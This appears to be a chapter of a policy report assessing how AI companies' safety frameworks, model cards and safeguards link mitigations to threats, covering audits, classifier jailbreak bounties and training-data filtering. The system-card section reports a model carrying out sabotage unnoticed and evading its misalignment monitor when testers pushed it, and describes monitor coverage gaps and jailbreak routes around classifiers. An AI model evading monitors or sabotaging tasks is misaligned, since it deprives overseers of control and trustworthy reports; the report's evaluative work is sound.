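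The legal vocabulary has spread to other texts. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a document that METR hosts, describes a process in which the developer compares its risk assessment with "systemic risk tiers", evaluates its mitigations against the measured risk and adds safety margins for uncertainty. The process includes all the right steps, but a company could copy it without analysing a single threat. To judge how well the safeguards match the threats, a reader would need the threat scenarios, the safeguard assigned to each and the test results.

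Having two documents also makes it harder to find out what a company has promised. Readers have to look beyond Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to learn how it handles cyberattacks, and beyond OpenAI's compliance document to find its detailed safeguard tests. If the two documents set different standards for the same threat, a regulator may be able to enforce only the lower one. A shared table listing every threat, its safeguards, the evidence for them and the document containing each commitment would show these differences.

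## Audits of what the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed audit of the published frameworks comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They drew up 65 criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks on each. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%.

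Most of the criteria have little to do with whether a safeguard fits a threat. Governance, such as having a risk officer or a board committee, accounts for a quarter of the total. A handful of criteria are more useful than the overall scores for assessing the link between threats and safeguards.

### How the scoring worked

The criteria turn the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues into a checklist with four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them against a tolerance, treating them with mitigations, and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for a partial answer. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than hedged ones such as "we may consider".

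One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. For each score, Stelling and colleagues published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a particular judgement.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted model cards and research papers. The team dropped these partly because large companies publish more of them, which could have given those companies an advantage. The newer scores therefore measure only what a company has promised in its framework.

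### The criteria that test the link

Five criteria or groups of criteria most directly concern the chain from threat to safeguard. The table's medians and shares are calculated from the study's published scores and weights.

| What the criterion asks | Best score | Median | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company model how risks lead to harm? | Meta, 41% | 14% | 10% |
| Does it justify that the safeguards required at each capability threshold keep risk within its tolerance? | Google DeepMind, 50% | 18% | 3.3% |
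| Does it set numerical targets for safeguards against misuse? | Anthropic and OpenAI, 10% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Does it show that those safeguards are good enough? | Six companies, 25% | 18% | 1.8% |
| Does it have assurance processes against loss of control? | OpenAI, 30% | 6% | 3.8% |

Only Meta and xAI (31%) stand out on risk modelling, Meta for its threat scenarios and xAI for its five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best published example. No company publishes the likelihood or severity of its scenarios, and none scores above 10% for feeding red-team findings back into its risk models. Nine of the twelve score zero for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, so their frameworks would do little to reveal a threat that has no mitigation.

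The second row of the table covers the step from evidence to tolerance. Google DeepMind gets the top score partly because it explains why more capable models need stronger security. For example, it argues that someone who stole a sufficiently capable model could use it to develop still more powerful ones. Half the companies, including Anthropic, score 10% or less. No company could give a full justification, because none states the probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm but sets no limit on its probability. Meta has the highest score for defining a risk tolerance, at only 22%.

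To show that its safeguards are good enough, a company would have to present evidence in advance, such as experiments showing that a planned amount of training achieves a stated resistance to jailbreaks, but none does. The six companies that scored 25% did so mostly by promising or describing tests. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, promise to re-evaluate their models with the safeguards in place. OpenAI has abandoned a similar method as flawed, so a company can earn points for promising a test that would provide only weak evidence.

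Among the 0% scores for numerical targets, xAI's is hard to explain because the company has published a target answer rate for restricted questions. A single rate doesn't meet the criterion, which requires a number for every capability threshold, but the scale has steps at 10% and 25%, so xAI could have received partial credit.

OpenAI scores highest on assurance processes, which would give positive evidence of safety, because it lists properties that a dangerously capable model should have. However, it does not make those properties measurable. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study promised an "affirmative case" without a plan for producing one, and Anthropic later dropped the promise. Seven of the twelve companies score 7% or less.

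The five rows make up about a fifth of the overall score. On these rows alone, with the same relative weights, Meta would come first with about 29%, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have 21% or 22%. But risk modelling accounts for half of the five rows' weight, and without it Google DeepMind would lead with about 30% and Meta would fall to 16%. Meta has described its threats more fully than its rivals, while Google DeepMind has done more to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

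### Security against theft and safeguards against misuse

Companies describe their protection against theft more precisely than their protection against misuse. The best score for security measures is 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards on deployed models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established practices from the computer industry, while no comparable standards exist for AI filters and monitoring.

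Amazon, which scored 74%, spends nearly three pages of its framework on security and names the encryption standards it uses, so an auditor could check whether the measures exist. But it scores only 50% for describing the level of protection those measures must reach as models become more capable, and 0% for quantifying that level.

OpenAI scores 75% for describing what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, but only 10% for describing what its security measures must achieve. Meta's scores are the reverse. It aims to reduce the risk of misuse to "moderate levels" but doesn't define them.

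### What the scores leave out

These audits score what companies promise in their frameworks, but a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A company with good internal practices but a brief framework would score too low. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and also that their criteria reward having a process, whatever its quality.

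The benchmark is deliberately demanding. It comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what is possible today. The 54% for combining the best commitments is a more realistic target, but on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers. A company with less capable models may make ambitious promises more easily because it is unlikely to have to keep them soon.

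The gap between the typical framework and the best available commitments is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%. Companies could narrow this gap by adopting arrangements that already exist elsewhere, such as internal audits. In risk analysis, the combined best is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues think the necessary methods may not exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly describes risk modelling for advanced AI as being at an early stage.

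SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses. G42 ranks third largely because of its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%. It does worse on the criteria that test the link between mitigations and threats, scoring 15% for risk modelling and 0% for showing that its safeguards against misuse are good enough. The scores don't suggest that SaferAI favoured G42 throughout, but SaferAI had a conflict of interest in grading a framework it helped to write.

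The study assesses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company's restraint would not be enough. Anthropic had scored 50% for its policy of halting if safeguards fell short. A drop to 10% on that criterion would lower its overall score by 1.3 points, roughly its whole lead over OpenAI. The risk reports introduced with the new version might raise its score for risk modelling, so the net effect is unclear.

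### Promises that companies weakened

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the study was under way. In Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind presents its third version as an expansion of the risks it covers and a refinement of how it assesses them. It did add threats, including harmful manipulation. But Stelling and colleagues compared the new text with the previous version and found several places where it had become weaker or vaguer:

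- Google DeepMind used to list what it would monitor after release, including misuse incidents, continued tests of the mitigations and updated threat models. The new text refers only to "post-market monitoring".
- It used to say that red-teaming and revised threat models would lead to updates of its safety cases. Now it "may" update them if it considers this necessary.
- It used to define a threshold for AI research partly by a doubling of the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024. Now the comparison is with unspecified "historical rates".
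- It can now take into account how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides whether to release one.

The first two changes directly affect the link between mitigations and threats. Under the older wording, an outsider could have asked whether Google DeepMind had updated a safety case after its threat model changed. The company can now answer that it didn't consider an update necessary.

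In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. The final August version says only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also leaves out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The timing is a good reason to want a public explanation, though it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

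Companies sometimes have good reasons for changing a promise. Stelling and colleagues say that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework weakened its commitments, but that the company explained its reasoning publicly and at length. They conclude that the frameworks currently work better for helping companies learn than for letting outsiders hold them to account. Changing a promise every few months may help a team that is still finding out what works, but regulators and customers need to know what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

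### What OpenAI's text requires and allows

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the framework using affordance theory, a method from the study of design that concerns what an object makes possible, easy or hard for people to do. In its terms, a speed bump "requests" that drivers slow down, while a locked gate "refuses" them entry. The researchers classified passages in the framework by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest terms, used for constraints that nobody can work around.

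They applied these terms to three sets of decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or an appointee), the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks in the framework with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks from published research.

Coggins and colleagues find that the framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of the 24 categories and research in three more. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, which include discrimination, fraud and environmental damage. This fairly describes the framework's narrow scope, but it is a weaker criticism than it seems, because OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harm and handles other risks elsewhere. The researchers note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and several other problems the framework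 doesn't cover. Counting categories also gives environmental harm the same weight as cyberattacks and weapons, although a safety policy might reasonably prioritize some harms over others.

The omissions within a category are more worrying. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations of help with chemical and biological weapons, but not with high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons, which the repository puts in the same category. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it calls only for research. The framework does not specify when to add safeguards if a model becomes useful for any of these other weapons.

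The second finding is that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a medium capability for severe harm. The evidence is that OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" ratings because they had made no practical difference to its work. OpenAI had already released o1 with medium ratings for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. "Allows" would be more accurate, since a medium rating hadn't triggered extra safeguards even before OpenAI removed it. But removing the ratings does make it harder for outsiders to see when a model is approaching the High threshold.

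The third and strongest finding is that OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can make decisions without it. A safeguard could therefore fit its threat perfectly and still never reach the product. The main check is the board's committee, which can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues doubt this check would work, partly because, they say, the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the committee. They cite the 2024 announcement that created the committee, but Altman left it in September of that year. Their other, better reason is that the board removed Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

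Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 90% for the same board oversight. Both papers quote the same passages, but Stelling and colleagues award points for the board's powers on paper, while Coggins and colleagues consider whether anyone would use them. Neither approach can establish whether the board would use its powers, because that would take a record of what it did when it disagreed with the leadership.

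The claim in the paper's title rests on the argument that the framework cannot "demand" anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that argument, no written policy could guarantee anything, however strict its wording, so the method could not be used to tell a firm commitment from a vague one. A PDF file could not refuse anything either, yet the researchers say that the framework "refuses" to let the Safety Advisory Group block the leadership.

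The title is right in a narrower sense. OpenAI does not commit to any particular safeguard against misuse, since it calls its examples illustrative, and it can rewrite the text, as it announced it would in August 2026. But the law has changed since the paper appeared, and California can now fine large developers for violating their own published frameworks, so the wording has consequences that it lacked in 2025. The partial pause in Astra's development also suggests that the framework influenced what OpenAI did.

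Coggins and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's framework, so their results can't show whether it is weaker than others. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found OpenAI's to be the second strongest.

### Newer grades for the same companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, including version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework and other recent revisions. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave its evidence to a panel of seven specialists in AI and governance. The panel assigned letter grades in six areas, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades, though not every panellist graded every area.

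Anthropic received a B− for safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, each got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have no framework, but each got a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, so a grade can reflect more than a framework's text.

The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute's panellists praised Meta's threat modelling but found the company's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

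These comments agree with much of what Stelling and colleagues found: thresholds rarely have numbers, independent oversight is weak and executives keep the final say. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, so only the grading was separate. Coggins and colleagues reached the same conclusion about executive power using a different method, but they too were reading the company's own text.

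The panel was harsher about broken or weakened promises. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from earlier commitments to pause, and one member wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade because the panel found its framework the most detailed in its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling. Both audits therefore rank Anthropic first. The 34% from Stelling and colleagues sounds worse than the panel's B− because they reserve 100% for work that is exemplary by the standards of much older industries.

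### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but well behind it in two broader rankings. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% in July 2025. In the 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind scores 2.01 overall and Meta 1.32, on a scale where a C is worth 2.

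The broader rankings count things outside a company's framework. In AI Lab Watch, about 70% of the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta comes from two categories. Google DeepMind scored 29% for assessing the risks of its models, compared with 1% for Meta, and 56% for advancing safety research, compared with 28%. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave the two companies' frameworks a C and a C−. Their grades differ more in other areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

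Stelling and colleagues score only the text of the frameworks. Meta commits more explicitly to modeling risks and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind more often says that it "may" act. But Meta's one-point lead means little because the scale's steps are so wide. Moving Google DeepMind up one step, from 25% to 50%, on the criterion for publishing risk models would add a full point to its overall score and close the gap. The two frameworks are in effect tied, and Google DeepMind's advantage lies in the testing and research it has published outside its framework.

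## Model cards, AI principles and catalogues of mitigations

Companies publish much of their testing in model cards and system cards. The amount of evidence these cards contain about safeguards depends largely on which company made the model.

### The cards of 500 downloadable models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 models that were most downloaded as of January 11, 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own computer, without any filter the developer might have put around it. The developer can then influence that user mainly through the model's training and the documents that come with it.

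The researchers checked whether each model had a card, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. They also searched the cards for words linked to twelve kinds of risk in a guide from NIST, the American standards agency. Nearly every model (498) had a card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and those about harmful bias in 183.

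These counts probably exaggerate how often the cards discuss danger. The search terms for weapons include any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts as mentioning weapons. "Capabilities" and "availability" both count as mentions of information security. "Environment" counts as a mention of environmental impact, although in a model card it often means a software set-up. But the list leaves out "safe", "jailbreak" and "red team", so a card that describes a thorough jailbreak test could score lower than one that only advertises its model.

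A word search also counts "we tested for bias" and "we did not test for bias" the same way. Even a perfect count would measure only disclosure, because a company may keep careful tests private or copy a standard warning without testing anything. Word counts are still useful for finding subjects missing from a card, since a customer who relies on the card will learn nothing about them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose giving independent auditors access to confidential material, including staff interviews and records of how the company made decisions.

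The study's more reliable finding is that documentation varies by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contain more of the search terms than cards for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The researchers also converted the text of each card into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped similar cards. Several developers' cards formed distinct groups, a result that doesn't depend on the flawed word list. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many search terms a card contained.

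Part of this pattern may come from developers reusing text. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500, so one company's habits heavily affect the results. The sample also excludes obscure models, whose cards may be worse. But the most popular models in the sample don't have fuller cards than the others, which suggests that demand from users doesn't lead to better safety documentation.

### Warnings and rules that nobody can check

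Chae and colleagues call many of the safety statements in these cards "non-operational". A typical example is that a model "may generate harmful content", with no explanation of what the developer tested, what went wrong or which attacks made the model less safe. Almost any harm would fit this warning, so it doesn't identify a specific threat that a mitigation could be linked to. Someone building a homework helper on the model could not learn from it whether a pupil can get round the safety training by asking for a role-play.

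Model cards also rarely include a standard disclosure that a model was trained on another model's answers. Such a model may refuse certain requests because of that training, even though the other model's developers had different products and threats in mind. Chae and colleagues call this the hidden heritage problem.

An acceptable use policy is more specific, but it depends on the user's cooperation. Google's policy for its open-weight Gemma models prohibits harmful, illegal and deceptive uses, among others, and allows Google to restrict a violator's use. It describes the threat in general terms and provides a measure against it. That measure may deter a company that worries about its reputation, but to stop a determined attacker, Google would have to discover the misuse and be able to end it. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way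 to do either.

Some usage policies may not bind the user. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models come with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence conflicts with a list of forbidden uses and often overrides it. About 61% of the 500 models have a permissive licence of this kind.

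The law leaves much of this gap open. The EU requires model providers to inform developers who build on their models, but it generally exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. Most open-weight models fall below the computing threshold in California's law.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" to replace vague warnings. A developer would list the models that influenced the new one and describe how it responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrases, role-play and conversations that escalate gradually. The developer would also give the size and date of the test and report how much effort it took to remove the safety training. An honestly completed card would describe a mitigation and provide evidence about it, but the template has no field for the attacker, the pathway or the level of risk the developer accepts. The card would therefore not help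 a reader decide whether a 95% refusal rate, for example, is high enough.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each safety hazard an identification number, as security engineers already do for software vulnerabilities. A developer could then state which hazard a fix addresses. The numbers would help most with flaws that have already been reported. The paper also criticises companies for presenting safety information in different formats. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Google uses model cards and separate safety documents for developers. Tracing a safeguard at Google may therefore require combining several documents.

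### Two safeguards in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

The best system cards are much more detailed. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that severe harm requires "a chain of successful steps" and that its safeguards "place barriers throughout that chain", which is close to the language of a bow-tie. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail to compare two safeguards with the six links. These are training the model to refuse dangerous biological requests and a misalignment monitor, which checks for signs that the model is doing something its user did not intend.

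| Link | Refusal training for biology | Misalignment monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A novice tries to make a known biological weapon | The model takes harmful cyber actions without authorisation |
| Pathway | The novice keeps asking for help with laboratory problems; the detailed scenarios are confidential | The model gains access it shouldn't have, evades controls or acts against a live system |
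| Step | When the model answers | While the model works, possibly after a harmful action |
| Mitigation | OpenAI describes the training and the filters behind it | OpenAI describes the monitor and where its coverage is incomplete |
| Evidence | Safety scores on requests kept out of training | Fewer warnings than for the previous model, but some successful evasion in tests |
| Residual risk | OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient | The same overall judgement |

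For biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous purposes, Astra scored 0.970, up from 0.911.

The dual-use score is more relevant to the pathway OpenAI describes, in which attackers persistently ask for dual-use information. If the score is the share of safe answers, someone who asked 200 such questions would get about six unsafe answers from the model alone. OpenAI relies on filters and account bans to stop such a person. The scores don't measure how far a novice could get with those six answers.

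Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to get a cautious upper limit on what the model might know, the score rose to 90%. A card with only the first score would have misled readers about the threat.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its filters to make them less likely to fail together. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why each layer also needs its own test. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, tried an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests. Versions with all production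 safeguards had refused every time, so a test of the complete product would not have revealed the weakness.

The misalignment monitor reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs while the model is working. Its coverage varies by product. OpenAI does not use it on one developer interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically. Customers can use these details to work out whether the monitor protects the product they are using.

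The evidence for the monitor is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and that it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or behaviour that is harder to detect. Two findings support the first explanation. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions in other tests, and it evaded monitoring largely when testers asked it to.

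For both safeguards, the comparison with a risk tolerance is the hardest link to check. The card summarises the internal Safeguards Report but leaves out details that might help attackers, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Readers therefore know that the leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but they cannot repeat the comparison behind that decision.

### From a principle to a practice

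A company's statement of principles is usually hard to link to a particular threat. Google's 2018 AI principles, for instance, included "be built and tested for safety" and "be accountable to people". Both could apply to a photo editor or to a model that can help make weapons, and neither specifies who might cause harm or by what steps. Accountability is especially hard to link to a threat because it mostly concerns who must answer for a decision, whatever the harm.

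Companies and governments often choose the same principles but mean different things by them. In a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed substantially on how to interpret these principles, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

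OpenAI's rules for teenagers show how a company can make a principle more specific. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes principles for users under 18. OpenAI's safety policies turn these into stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI trained its Astra model to follow these limits, so it should not, for example, engage in romantic role-play with a teenager. Protections outside the model include break reminders and parental controls.

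OpenAI then tested how well Astra followed the rules in six areas, using difficult examples based on real conversations. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI has therefore gone beyond the general aim of protecting teenagers by naming harms, describing specific mitigations and providing some evidence.

The connection is weaker where the system has to recognise a teenager. Many of the stricter rules apply only when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, but the company ran these tests with the protections already on, so they don't measure how often the system identifies teenagers correctly. If it mistook one teenager in ten for an adult, those teenagers would not get the stricter rules, even if the model scored perfectly in all six areas. The tests also measure whether the model follows OpenAI's standards, not whether following them reduces eating disorders or unhealthy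 dependence, which is harder to establish.

Defenders of AI principles can fairly reply that nobody meant principles to work as controls. A principle gives a company direction before it knows all the threats. An employee who thinks a new product treats teenagers badly can appeal to a principle without producing a threat model, and the complaint may lead the company to find a harm it had not considered. Principles also outlast filters designed for one generation of models.

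This defence justifies having principles, but principles aren't evidence that a company has reduced a risk. Chae and colleagues keep abstract principles such as fairness and explainability out of their safety card and ask for observed behaviour instead. A company could publish both its principles and a safety card, and show which practices follow from each principle.

### A catalogue of 831 mitigations

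Catalogues of mitigations have the opposite problem. They list many specific measures but often don't state the threat. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri and colleagues at the MIT AI Risk Initiative collected 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, research papers and a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The team initially used AI assistants to extract the measures, but these missed some, merged others and occasionally invented new ones, so people checked the results against the original documents.

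The researchers sorted 815 of the measures into four categories and 23 subcategories. The largest category was operational processes, such as testing and monitoring, with 295 measures. Governance had 248, transparency had 171, and technical and security controls had 101. Only nine measures concerned model alignment, which means making a model follow human values and intentions.

The small number for alignment doesn't show that companies neglect it. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how widely organisations use it. The totals also depend on how the researchers defined the categories and how finely each document divided its advice. One document might list five kinds of audit separately, while another covers all of alignment in a single entry.

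The catalogue contains 127 testing and auditing measures and 125 risk management measures, together about 30% of the total. Many of these are ways to find or assess threats, so a company that adopted them all could understand its risks well but have few barriers against them.

Many of the 831 measures came without a statement of the risk they were meant to address. The researchers recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each measure, but had no separate field for the threat. They considered organising the catalogue by risk, but instead combined the stage at which a measure applies with whether it is technical or organisational. This helps a manager assign work to the right team, but doesn't help them find every measure against a given threat.

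Saeri and colleagues "strongly believe" that future work is needed to match mitigations to risks. They point out that an organisation worried about misinformation probably needs different measures from one worried about a model's dangerous capabilities. The MIT team's own AI Risk Repository could supply the list of risks.

One of the 13 documents, by Gipiškis and colleagues, comes closer because it pairs sources of risk with measures. It matches the poisoning of fine-tuning data (secretly adding harmful examples to the data used for a model's later training) with data cleaning and checks for poisoning. A company using this pair would still have to work out how an attacker could get the examples into its data, whether cleaning happens after that point, and how many poisoned examples the checks would miss.

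## Tests of whether safeguards reduce the threat

When a company says its safeguard works, it may mean that a filter blocks the requests it should block, that bypassing the filter takes a lot of time and skill, or that someone who wants to cause harm is now less able to do so. Safeguards exist to reduce harm, but that is the hardest of these effects to measure. Companies have published many block rates, a few careful measurements of the effort needed to bypass a safeguard, and almost nothing that shows how much harm a safeguard prevents.

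### How often a classifier blocks an attack

Anthropic's classifiers have undergone some of the most detailed public tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier screens what a user types and another screens the model's answer as it appears. To train both, the researchers wrote a list of forbidden and permitted topics, called a constitution, and had a language model produce sample questions and answers for each. They added translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks so that the classifiers would also recognise disguised requests.

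The researchers then tested the system on jailbreaks they had kept out of the training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers also raised refusals on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by about 24%. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct, so the increase in mistaken refusals could be smaller.

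The 95% is an average over one collection of attacks. Adding clumsy attacks to the collection would raise the figure without making anyone safer. Real attackers also keep changing their approach until something works, and testing against a fixed collection cannot reproduce this.

### Paying people to get past it

A bounty is a better way to measure effort. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten dangerous questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

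The prototype underwent more than 3,000 hours of testing, but it refused far more harmless requests than the later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The two best-known results therefore come from different systems, and Anthropic had not yet shown that one classifier could achieve both.

Testing for universal jailbreaks fits the threat from a novice who needs many answers and, as Sharma and colleagues add, can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The test is less informative about the threat from an expert who lacks only one piece of information.

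One participant appeared to have succeeded, but a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier separately would have missed the error, because the classifier was working correctly.

Anthropic has since redesigned the system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, so they built one that reads each answer together with the question. To save computing, they later added a first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more computing. In the final version, the first check reads the model's internal activity. The table compares the four versions they tested. A serious bypass is an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered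 with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Customer traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
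| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found its one serious bypass after 30 hours, and no attack got all eight questions answered at that level of detail.

The final version looks almost four times as hard to bypass as the old design, but that comparison depends on a single bypass. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four bypasses on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. The fall in cost is much clearer, and it matters for safety because a company is less likely to switch off a safeguard that is cheap to run.

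A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This difficulty may be reassuring if the threat is a novice working alone, but less so if an expert publishes the method and the novice copies it.

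Disguising a request to get past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions in two ways, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. Both would be complete failures of the safeguard in a count of successful jailbreaks, even though an attacker would get much less help than from an unprotected model. The researchers warn that other disguises might reduce accuracy less.

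### Taking dangerous material out of the training data

Classifiers can't protect an open-weight model that someone runs privately, but its developer can try to keep it from learning dangerous material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested training data filtering on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering made the model worse at answering questions whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Restoring the lost ability took up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say this is orders of magnitude more than it takes to undo refusal training, but estimate that the computing would still cost less than $100.

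Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well each could predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

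However, most of the average loss came from a single family of viruses, and the filter barely affected the results for some others. A developer worried about a particular virus would need the result for that virus. The filter's effect was also easy to reverse. Even for the largest model, about $80 of computing restored the lost ability for someone who had the missing data and knew how to retrain a model. Those conditions might stop a novice, but one skilled person could retrain the model and share it with everyone else.

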